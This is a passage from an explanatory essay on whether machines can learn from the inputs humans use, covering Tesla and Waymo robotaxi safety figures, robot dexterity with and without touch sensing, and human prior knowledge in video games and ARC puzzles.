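The investigation is now an engineering analysis, which Jalopnik says covers about 3.2 million vehicles and is often the last step before a recall. In a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, due by 12 August. It asked how far away each sensor can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and direct sunlight, compared with clear conditions. It excluded conditions that a car can handle itself, noting that wipers may deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure settings with some bright light. It also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency thinks is relevant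 to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The document's contents aren't public. At the time of the letter, NHTSA had not concluded that the cars were defective.

### Waymo's safety figures

The best evidence for Waymo's approach is its safety record. On its safety page, Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and it compares their crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same cities.

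| Kind of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo took the human rates from police reports, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that NHTSA estimates people never report to the police. That correction is uncertain, and Waymo says under-reporting may vary from place to place. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

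The last row of the table is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, Waymo's true rate is very probably below 0.03 per million miles. The count could be slightly low because Waymo includes a crash only after it gets a police report confirming the severity.

Outsiders have examined parts of this record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, judged for itself which crashes were serious enough for a police report. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The institute isn't wholly independent, since Waymo quotes its chief research officer under the heading of research partners. Fortune (2026) quotes David Zipper, a transport researcher at MIT, as writing that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more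 or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Waymo also grants that no perfect comparison exists. Still, errors in the benchmark would have to be very large to remove a gap of this size, at least on city streets.

### Three million miles without an injury

Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. It launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with employees on board to monitor the cars, and began counting miles without them on 22 January 2026. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reports that Tesla claimed 380,000 such miles in July, with "zero notable incidents". Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that it claimed a million on 3 September.

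By 18 October, Tesla's robotaxis had driven 3,112,541 miles without a driver in six cities in Texas and Florida. That total is the sum of the mileages for each city, which are the same in two accounts of Tesla's safety report, Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) and TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). Tesla reports that over those miles its robotaxis injured nobody, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists.

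A record of zero puts an upper limit on the underlying rate. Suppose that crashes happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of having none in $n$ miles is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n}.$$

The chance of no injury crashes in $n$ miles, $e^{-\lambda n}$, is 5% when $\lambda = \ln 20 / n$, or about $3/n$. A clean record would be even less likely at a higher rate, so the rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 3.11 million miles, that limit is 0.96 injury crashes per million. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance, or 2.9 per million, so on these figures its robotaxis are safer than people by this measure.

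That wasn't yet clear in July. The website Live in the Future calculated that an average human driver would have had about a 35% chance of covering 380,000 miles without an injury crash. The evidence comes mainly from the miles driven since then, and about two-thirds of the total came after 3 September.

The zero also depends on how Tesla counts. According to Tesla Mag, the injury figure includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla mentions one excluded case, in which a vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and someone went to hospital. Few people would blame the robotaxi, but Waymo's figures include crashes of this sort. Counting that crash raises the 95% limit to about 1.5 per million miles, still well below the human rate. If the rule excludes other injuries, the limit is higher still.

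The same arithmetic shows where three million miles are too few. The first three human rates in this table are Tesla's estimates, the serious-injury rate is Waymo's for Austin, and the death rate is roughly the recent US average.

| Kind of crash | Human crashes expected in 3.11 million miles | Chance of none at the human rate | Clean miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 9.1 | 0.01% | 1 million |
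| Airbag deployed | 4.1 | 2% | 2.3 million |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | 0.52 | 59% | 18 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.53 | 59% | 18 million |
| Death | 0.04 | 96% | 250 million |

An average human driver would more likely than not have covered the same distance without hitting a pedestrian or seriously hurting anyone, so Tesla's clean record gives little information about the crashes that matter most. Even Waymo's total distance is only just long enough to give useful information about deaths.

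There is even less data for the conditions in which cameras are most doubtful. Tesla's cars drove 113,000 of the miles in rain, which puts the upper limit on their injury crash rate at 27 per million miles, about nine times the human average. For the 862,000 miles at night, the limit is 3.5, also above the average. The published breakdown has no figure for fog, dust or glare. The data also leaves out fast roads, if AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) is right that the service keeps to low-speed streets and parking lots. The article, written with AI and then edited, counts 43 robotaxi crash reports in NHTSA's files, including some from cars with monitors on board. None of the crashes happened on a highway, and the median speed before the crash was 1 mph.

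Injury counts can also leave out dangerous driving that hasn't yet hurt anyone. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes.

Tesla has since announced a larger total. Kothari reports the 2 December claim in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* but notes that the figure might include miles driven with a supervisor. Ten million miles without an injury crash would lower the upper limit on Tesla's injury crash rate to 0.3 per million miles, below Waymo's 0.67, but only if every mile was driverless and Tesla counted injuries as Waymo does.

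Reporting rules can also make robotaxis look worse than they are compared with human drivers. In February, Fortune (2026) put the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at eight times the human rate, based on 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. Robotaxi companies must report any contact that causes damage, but human drivers don't report about 60% of their damage-only crashes to the police, so some of the gap comes from the difference in reporting. Tesla also had an employee on board for almost all of those miles, so that service was different from the one it now describes.

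### Two fleets that differ in more than their sensors

Waymo's 0.67 and Tesla's zero are not a fair comparison of lidar and cameras, because the fleets drive in different cities and Waymo's record covers far more roads and years. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, so where a fleet drives can greatly affect its crash rate.

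Maps are another difference. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes its detailed street maps as a kind of memory that helps most in poor visibility and on complicated roads. They give the car the kind of knowledge a local driver has of a street, and would presumably also help a car that has only cameras. Waymo also has separate software that checks each planned movement and can block it. The maps and checks may account for some of Waymo's low crash rate, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

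Supervision further complicates the comparison. Tesla's robotaxi figures include trips on which a remote operator assisted the car or took control, and the much larger record of FSD in customers' cars measures the software and an attentive driver together. Over twelve months in North America, customers' cars using FSD had one serious collision per 6.0 million miles, against an estimated one per 0.66 million for the average American driver, according to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*. Tesla presents this as a ninefold improvement, but it is threefold when compared with people driving Teslas by hand with the usual safety aids switched on, who had one per 2.0 million. Some of that threefold difference may reflect when drivers choose to use FSD, since Tesla acknowledges in *Article 39* that its fleet-wide studies don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or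 the difficulty of the driving.

Each company also has a lot to gain from its answer. Tesla has sold millions of cars without lidar and has told their owners that software will make the cars drive themselves. It can't keep that promise if driverless service needs lidar. Waymo has already paid for its sensors, its maps and more than fifteen years of testing, and Axios points out that the safety standards it recommends would favour a company with that head start.

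An ablation like the one on the Kalamang grammar book would isolate the effect of the sensors. Waymo could replay the same drives with lidar and radar switched off and publish how many hazards its software then missed. Thirumalai's remark about removing sensors suggests that Waymo has done something similar. Tesla may also have relevant results, because it went from radar and cameras to cameras alone within a single fleet. In its letter, NHTSA asks for any tests in poor visibility from before and after that change, although Tesla may ask the agency to keep its answers confidential.

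## Skilled hands and the missing record of touch

Several companies hope to teach robots to use their hands from videos of people doing tasks such as lighting a match. These videos don't record what the person feels, whereas a car that uses only cameras to observe its surroundings still measures its own motion. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that teaching robots from such videos won't work because human dexterity depends on touch, which the videos leave out.

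Brooks says that Figure, which makes humanoid robots, plans to teach them new skills from first-person video of people doing everyday tasks. Tesla, another humanoid maker, has workers wear five cameras on helmets and backpacks while they fold T-shirts or pick things up, according to a press report he quotes. Brooks has worked on robot hands since the 1970s. He also has a competing business that builds wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors have asked him why the company bothers when humanoids are about to take over.

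### Why speech was easier

Brooks accepts that systems can learn human skills from recordings, as they have with speech, images and text. But in each case, he says, engineers already knew how to record and transmit the signal in a form that people could use. Telephone engineers, for instance, worked out which parts of a voice they had to keep for the listener to understand it. Brooks reasons that if the listener understands the compressed signal, it still contains all the information needed to understand speech.

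The inference from human performance is soundest here, at least as far as the input is concerned. The listener gets only the compressed signal, so the same-input condition holds. Nobody can run the same check on touch, because we can't record everything a hand feels and play it back to someone else.

A recording of touch would have to be detailed. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of the hand, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons add information about stretch and force.

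### Lighting a match with numb fingertips

Brooks's most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who has studied human touch for decades at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, she repeats the task with her fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic. She repeatedly fails to pick a match out of the box, then fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table. She returns to the box, straightens the matches, gets hold of one and fumbles with it until it points the right way. She lights it, but the whole task takes about four times as long.

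Two videos of one person illustrate the effect but don't measure its average size. Other research also finds that people handle objects worse without touch. In *Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture*, Miall studied people who have permanently lost their sense of touch, and notes that grip errors such as slips also appear when fingers are too cold to feel properly or when researchers numb them.

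The match videos show that the woman normally uses fingertip touch, which a robot with only cameras lacks, so the same-input condition fails. Fingertip touch isn't strictly necessary, because she succeeded without it, but she was slower. Her seven seconds are a human baseline for someone who can feel the match, and they don't show that a robot without touch could be as fast. Even her slower time isn't a baseline for cameras alone, since she could still feel forces in her muscles and in the rest of her hand. She might also have improved with practice, as the ophthalmologists did at telling a patient's sex from the retina.

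The recorded-knowledge condition also fails, though less obviously. A video of the seven-second attempt shows where her fingers went but not how hard they squeezed, and a firm grip can look the same as a loose one. The video also contains none of the fumbling. A robot without touch would have to recover from failed grasps by sight, which skilled people with normal feeling seldom demonstrate. Brooks would rather collect data with devices such as one from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person wears a robot hand mounted parallel to their own. The robot hand's touch sensors record the contact along with the movement.

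### Robots that learned without touch

Brooks supports his case with Benjie Holson's list of weaknesses in current robot training. Holson, a colleague at Brooks's company, includes the lack of touch and of force feedback at the wrists, and a precision of only one to three centimetres. He had also set a "Humanoid Olympics" of fifteen household tasks, which he chose to be beyond what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He expected robots to take a year or more to achieve the hardest.

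Within about three months, the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Holson told the magazine that he had "wildly underestimated what’s possible with vision-only and simple manipulators". He had thought inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing, but when he visited the company, he learned that its robots had none.

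Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes robots that turned a sock inside out, washed a greasy pan and used a key. Their average success rate was 52%. The company started with a model already trained on a large collection of robot data, then trained it further on demonstrations that people recorded by operating the robots remotely. Most tasks had under nine hours of demonstrations. When the company started instead with a model trained on images and text but no robot data, it didn't succeed at any of the tasks. Nine hours was enough only because the earlier training had supplied so much prior knowledge.

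Holson's explanation is that a camera on the robot's wrist, close to the fingers, lets the robot see forces indirectly. The camera shows the rubber on the fingers bending when they grip something, and the bread giving way under the knife. Joint positions may help too, since an arm that meets resistance stops short of its target. Touch and vision therefore overlap more than Brooks's argument allows.

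But a success rate of 52% is far below what a person would manage, and Holson warns that the robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. These results don't refute Brooks's argument against the idea that humanoids will soon do any manual job as well as people, but they do count against his stronger claim that visual data alone "can't possibly be enough" to learn dexterity from.

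They also don't test the plan he attributes to Figure and Tesla, because Physical Intelligence recorded people operating robots, not people using their own hands. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) come closer in *EgoScale*. They trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video of people working with their hands, with estimates of wrist and finger movements but no record of touch. They then trained it on demonstrations, usually 100 per task, by a robot with 22 joints in each hand. The robot had to roll up a shirt, separate one card from a deck, use tongs, unscrew a bottle cap and transfer liquid with a syringe. Its policy, the trained program that turns input into movements, received camera images and joint positions.

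More video helped steadily. The average score for completing the tasks rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. This score gives credit for partial progress, so 0.71 doesn't mean that the robot succeeded 71% of the time. The error in predicting people's hand movements also fell, following the formula

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln D.$$

Zheng and colleagues define $D$ as hours of video, but the predicted error would then be negative at 20,000 hours, so $D$ must be in thousands of hours. On that reading, the predicted error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, dropping by about 0.002 each time the amount of video doubles.

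So video without touch teaches a robot something useful about handling cards and bottle caps. But every robot in the study also learned from robot demonstrations. In a harder test, the model was given a single robot demonstration of each new task, and it succeeded 88% of the time at folding a shirt and 55% at unscrewing bottles. This worked only after extra training on about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings, made with matching cameras. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists as open questions how far the trend with more video will continue and how much it depends on the robot's human-like hand.

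### Remote control as a test

If a person operating a robot by remote control sees only the robot's camera images, gets no touch feedback and still succeeds, the images contain enough information for that task at that speed. As with the doctors' error rates, the operator's failure rate is an upper limit on the failure rate of the best policy with the same input.

The operator also has to use the robot's hands. Physical Intelligence didn't attempt Holson's task of hanging up an inside-out shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. More data wouldn't have helped, and people's ability to hang up shirts didn't show that this robot could learn to do it.

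Operators who work without touch feedback also produce better training data than people working with bare hands. They respond only to images that the system can record and to what they already know, so their recordings show how to do the task without touch, including how to recover from mistakes.

The test is more informative the more closely the operator's inputs match the policy's. Many operators watch the robot directly instead of through its cameras, and some control it by moving a second arm that they hold. An operator also remembers what happened a few seconds ago, while a simple policy may get only the latest images. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Physical Intelligence model that can receive up to six past images from each camera, one second apart. The paper compares the model with ten expert operators at folding a shirt on a type of robot that neither the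 model nor the operators had used for this task before. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%. The near-tie is impressive, but it is evidence about the images only if the operators were watching the same camera feeds as the model.

An operator's failure is harder to interpret. In *DexTeleop-0* (2026), novices succeeded in inserting a gear 28% of the time, while experienced operators using the same remote-control interface succeeded 80% of the time, so the novices mostly lacked skill, not information. Operators also struggle with some tasks that machines can do. In *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026), a helper program reliably rotated objects in a robot's fingers, which is difficult by ordinary remote control.

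*An Immersive Virtual Reality Bimanual Telerobotic System With Haptic Feedback* (2025) reports a test in which an operator had to grasp objects in a box whose contents the camera couldn't see. This was impossible without touch feedback. With it, the operator grasped a bottle in 56% of attempts, a hole punch in 52% and an extension cord in 44%. A person reaching into the box with a bare hand would find the bottle almost at once, but that doesn't show that a robot could learn to do it from the camera's images, which are the same wherever the bottle is.

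### One task: assembling gears

*Towards Human-Like Manipulation* also includes a task that comes close to a complete test. An operator assembled gears with a remote-controlled robot, guided only by stereo images in a virtual-reality headset. The operator succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts, which took 75 minutes including breaks, or 45 seconds per attempt. When the headset also displayed force and touch readings from the robot, the operator succeeded 93 times in 65 minutes.

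The images alone were therefore enough for 85% success at that pace. Even allowing for chance in 100 attempts, the operator's true success rate was very probably above 75%. The eight additional successes with force readings suggest that the images lack some useful information, but a difference of that size could be due to chance, or to practice if the session with the readings came later.

The researchers then trained policies for the same task. Their policy succeeded 60% of the time with force data and 45% without. An earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0, succeeded 40% of the time. If the policies' cameras showed roughly what the headset showed, missing touch can't explain why the policy without force data fell 40 points short of the operator. The shortfall must then come from the demonstrations, what the policy had learned beforehand or the training procedure.

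Yet adding force data raised the policy's success rate by 15 points. This is compatible with the operator's result, because a person has had years of practice at judging contact by eye, while a policy has only a few dozen or a few hundred demonstrations to learn from. Force readings directly give the policy information about contact that it would otherwise have to learn to infer from the images.

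Other studies of operators had similar results. In *ViHaTeleop* (2026), touch feedback raised the success rates of nine operators on all six tasks, by 2 to 16 percentage points. In *Now You Feel It, Now You See Me* (2026), 15 people succeeded in 7 of 45 attempts without information about force, 14 of 45 when a coloured map showed the force, and 16 of 45 when arrows showed it, but these differences could have been due to chance.

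### The same robot with and without touch

The most direct way to measure what touch adds is to add touch sensing to a robot and change nothing else. Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, did this with a robot arm whose gripper had touch-sensitive pads on the inside of its fingers. Every policy for a given task learned from the same demonstrations. All of them received images from two cameras away from the wrist, and some also received wrist images, touch data or both. The table gives the success rates in 60 attempts for the three tasks that the researchers tested with all four combinations of inputs.

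| Task | Neither | Wrist images | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Inserting a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Wrist images more than doubled the success rate on every task, which supports Holson's point that a close camera can reveal contact. Touch helped even more, and it still helped when the robot already had wrist images. On two tasks, the robot scored lower with both than with touch alone. This may be chance, or the policy may have used the extra images badly, as Tesla's software seems to have done with radar. When the robot only had to place a rigid block, it succeeded 60% of the time with or without touch.

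Operators completed 202 of the 231 plug insertions they recorded, so the gripper could do the task. The best policy failed half the time even with every sensor available, so supplying the missing touch data didn't bring the robot up to human performance.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Physical Tactile Cues Matter for Contact-Rich Imitation Learning?*, found a gain of about the same size with a different sensor, a soft fingertip with an internal camera that films how it deforms. Adding touch to a robot that already had a wrist camera raised its overall success rate from 58% to 79% in 90 attempts. The gain was largest for turning a test tube in the gripper and smallest for putting a peg in a hole. In *Multi-Resolution Tactile Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Manipulation* (2026), policies with only cameras failed, while one with several touch sensors averaged 80% success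 on five tasks after just 30 demonstrations of each.

These results are hard to reconcile with a robot that learned to use a key without any force sensing, unless the amount of training matters. Physical Intelligence had hours of demonstrations for each task and a model with extensive earlier training. Holson's summary was that "you just throw more video demonstrations at it, and it works". Touch may mostly reduce the number of demonstrations needed when contact leaves visible traces, and be indispensable only when it doesn't, as in the closed-off box. Nobody has tested this by varying the number of demonstrations with and without touch on the same tasks.

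*Imagining the Sense of Touch* (2026) provides some more direct evidence that camera policies overlook information in their images. Researchers trained a program to predict touch readings from images and the robot's own position, then gave the predictions to a policy. The policy recovered much of the benefit of real touch sensors. Predictions computed from the robot's existing input can't add information to it, so they must have made the existing information easier to use.

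*Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes another way to get the same effect. The researchers trained a "teacher" policy with both cameras and touch, then trained a "student" with only cameras to imitate it. On four benchmark tasks, an ordinary camera policy succeeded 61.5% of the time, the student 77.5% and the teacher 79.5%. On four tasks with a real robot, the student succeeded 72.5% of the time, against 50% for the ordinary policy. Some of the improvement may come from having a good teacher of any kind. But the student almost matched the teacher on the benchmark tasks without using touch, so the images for those tasks contained nearly all the information it needed.

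In this experiment, touch mattered much more in the training data than in the input. That partly supports Brooks, though for a different reason from the one he gives. A robot may learn a task much better from recordings that include touch, even if it can later perform the task without it. A company that films only bare-handed workers has no data for training a teacher that uses touch, however many hours it films.

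## Video games and puzzles: what people know before they start

Physical Intelligence's robots learned chores quickly because of their earlier training. People bring far more earlier learning to a new task. Experimenters can't remove that learning, but they can change the task so that some of it no longer applies. Video games suit this method because a programmer can redraw everything on the screen without changing the rules.

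### The same game with different pictures

For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a platform game in which the player moves a small figure with the arrow keys. The figure has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and an angry pink creature, fetch a key and take it to a door. A mistake sends it back to the start. The researchers asked players to finish as quickly as possible but didn't tell them the goal.

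They then changed how the game looked but kept the layout, the goal and the shortest route the same. In one other version, they changed how the ladders worked instead. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
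| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures like those of platforms and ladders fill the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, with coins and ice cream for dangers and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures fill the empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects, and decoy blocks cover the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 |
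| All these visual clues are hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went for the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. The picture of a key helps only players who already know what keys are for, so a learner without that knowledge would lose nothing if a block replaced it.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that general expectations matter more than particular facts such as "keys open doors". The two they rank highest are that distinct objects are worth exploring and that things that look alike behave alike. Players' times support this ranking only weakly. Adding decoys to the plain-block version added 3.4 minutes, and making every platform look different added 2.9. But plain blocks alone added 2.5 minutes and filling the empty space added 2.9, so the four effects are about the same size.

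Those four increases would bring the original 1.8 minutes to 13.5, but players took 20 minutes when the researchers hid everything at once. One kind of knowledge apparently makes up for the loss of another, so removing them one at a time understates how much people rely on them. Even 20 minutes may be too low. Many people gave up on that version, although the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, and an average over those who finished would leave out the slowest.

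Even in the hardest version in the table, people still knew that things fall, that the left arrow should move the figure left, and that a game has a goal somebody can reach. Turning the screen of the original game on its side, so that gravity pulled sideways, raised the time to finish to about three minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys. The researchers also made a version with every visual clue hidden, gravity reversed and the keys scrambled. They had great trouble finishing it themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

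### A program that starts with almost nothing

To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues ran a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error. They chose one that also seeks out unfamiliar situations, because standard programs made no progress when the only reward came at the end.

The full game was too large even for this program, so the researchers used a smaller one in which a robot has to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 inputs. Another forty played it with unfamiliar textures and took two minutes and 6,500 inputs. The program needed about 4 million inputs for either version, which is about 1,300 times as many as people needed with the original pictures and about 600 times as many as they needed with the unfamiliar textures.

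The program was also about as fast when the researchers hid the meaning of objects, buried the objects among decoys or disguised the empty space. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, and then it needed nearly twice as many inputs. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns in every part of an image. This gives even a supposedly blank learner a useful inductive bias, the assumption that similar-looking things matter in similar ways. The program's figures are averages of five successful runs, so they may not show whether a change made it fail more often.

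The experiment shows that prior knowledge explains much of people's speed, but it can't show whether such knowledge explains the rest. The remaining 600-fold lead could come from knowledge the researchers left in place, or from people learning more from the same experience. Either way, a person finishing the game in two minutes did not show that a program could learn it from two minutes of play. The program did eventually learn the small game, so the unmet condition was the supply of prior knowledge. Without it, the program needed millions of extra attempts.

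Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, the researchers hid extra rewards in the empty space. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A puzzle that should need little knowledge

The AI researcher François Chollet argues that any comparison of intelligence has to take such differences into account. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience, and how far it has to generalize. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of experience, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a system can become good at almost anything with unlimited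 practice. The people and the program in Dubey's experiment can't be ranked by this definition, because their prior knowledge was so different.

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to make comparisons fairer. An ARC puzzle usually has two to five example pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver gets a new first grid and has to produce the second, with every square correct. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 squares, with ten possible colours. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, but they do rely on what Chollet calls core knowledge: an understanding that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, the ability to count, and a grasp of simple geometry such as symmetry and connectedness.

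Here is an invented puzzle, much easier than a real one. The letters stand for blue, red and green squares, and the dots stand for black squares.

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
. B .     . . .      . . .     . . .      . . G     ? ? ?
. . .  →  . . .      R . .  →  . . .      . . .  →  ? ? ?
. . .     . B .      . . .     R . .      . . B     ? ? ?
```

Most people would probably say that coloured squares fall, so the green one lands in the middle row, on top of the blue one. But other rules also fit both examples. One is "put every coloured square at the bottom of its column", which would put the green square where the blue one is. Another is "blue and red squares fall, and other colours stay where they are", which would leave the test grid unchanged. Ten colours can fill a 3 by 3 grid in a billion ways, and for each of those grids, some rule fits both examples and gives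 that grid as the answer.

People reach one answer because they assume that a coloured square is an object that doesn't vanish, that two objects can't be in the same place, and that a falling object stops when it lands on something. They also assume that colour makes no difference unless an example shows otherwise. Neither example contains two coloured squares, so the idea that they would collide comes entirely from the solver. A third example in which one square lands on another would help a learner without these assumptions, but more computing power wouldn't.

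Real puzzles combine several such ideas. In one from ARC-AGI-2, the harder set released in 2025, coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes act as a key. The solver has to count the holes in each of the other shapes and give it the colour of the rectangle with the same number.

### What the tests on people prove

The first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, had little human testing. Two people tried the private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the second set on 407 people from a wide range of occupations. After a short introduction to the interface, they worked alone at computers for 90 minutes. They earned a fixed fee plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. The final test sets include only puzzles that at least two people solved.

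The designers treat this as proof that the puzzles can be solved from their examples, and two people are enough to show it because nobody fills in a hundred squares correctly by luck. The solvers had no training on the puzzles, and their scores had no clear relation to their jobs or to their experience of programming, mathematics or puzzles. The examples must therefore be enough when combined with what ordinary adults know. That doesn't mean the examples are enough by themselves, as the falling squares show, because the right answer to an ARC puzzle depends partly on what its designer expected other people to assume.

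The perfect human score also depends on the choice of puzzles, because the designers dropped any that fewer than two people solved. Chollet and colleagues report that individual attempts succeeded 66% or 75% of the time, depending on how they averaged them. The 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2 therefore describes what a small group can solve between them, like the team of doctors in Ng's X-ray example. A machine that scores 80% may be better than most of the group's members. The people also had some practice, since a session included 26 attempts on average.

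### Systems that started with different things

Researchers can study how much prior knowledge a machine needs more easily than how much a person needs, because engineers choose what to give the machine. ARC systems range from one that learned only from the puzzle it was solving to models trained on much of the web.

Isaac Liao and colleagues built the most extreme of these, CompressARC, and describe it in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025). It has no pretraining and no training puzzles. It starts afresh on each puzzle and searches for the shortest description of the whole puzzle, including the missing answer. This follows the principle of minimum description length, under which the best rule is the one that takes the fewest symbols to state. "Coloured squares fall" is shorter than "blue and red squares fall, and other colours stay where they are", so the principle would rule out the second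 without a further example. But a description's length depends on the language it is written in. CompressARC gets its prior knowledge from its network's design, which Liao and colleagues call heavily engineered.

The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in *Less is More* (2025), learns from ARC-type puzzles but no text. It has about seven million parameters, far fewer than a large language model. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working numbers. A small network updates the working numbers several times using the puzzle and the draft, then revises the draft and repeats the cycle. According to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), the Tiny Recursive Model did better than a similar model with 27 million parameters, which scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1.

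Case and Danger used no neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). Their program, AlexNot, searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for the kinds of patterns core knowledge covers.

The table compares these systems with some that began with general pretraining. The public puzzles are on the web. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, keeps the private ones for its competitions and the semi-private ones mainly for testing companies' models.

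| System | What it started with | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC, 2025 | A specially designed network and the puzzle itself | 20–34%, public | 4%, public |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 2025 | Training on ARC-type puzzles | 45%, public | 8%, public |
| AlexNot, 2026 | Hand-written pattern detectors | – | 13%, public |
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 competition | A pretrained model and many generated puzzles | – | 24%, private |
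| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | General pretraining, perhaps including similar puzzles | – | 38%, semi-private |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | The same | 98.5%, semi-private | 95.8%, semi-private |

The scores for the two small networks come from ARC Prize. The Opus 4.5 scores come from ARC Prize's review of the 2025 competition, and the GPT-6.2 scores come from ARC Prize's current results.

CompressARC sees only the puzzle it is solving, so its score on ARC-AGI-1 shows that a good preference for short rules can replace a lot of data on simple puzzles. But Chollet and colleagues treat any score under 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise, so CompressARC's 4% there means very little. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 are harder because they combine several rules, and the systems that do well on them learned from much more data.

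Pretraining wasn't enough either. Chollet and colleagues say that companies scaled up their basic language models by more than 10,000 times between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best score on ARC-AGI-1 stayed around 34%. The score rose when systems began to adapt to each puzzle while solving it, by reasoning at length before answering or by adjusting their parameters on the puzzle's own examples. An early version of OpenAI's o3 reached 88% in late 2024, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle. The improvement came from a better procedure, which falls under the condition on feasible learning. For about five years before that, a pessimist could have pointed to puzzles that any adult could solve and machines couldn't, and wrongly concluded that machines would always lack something needed to solve them.

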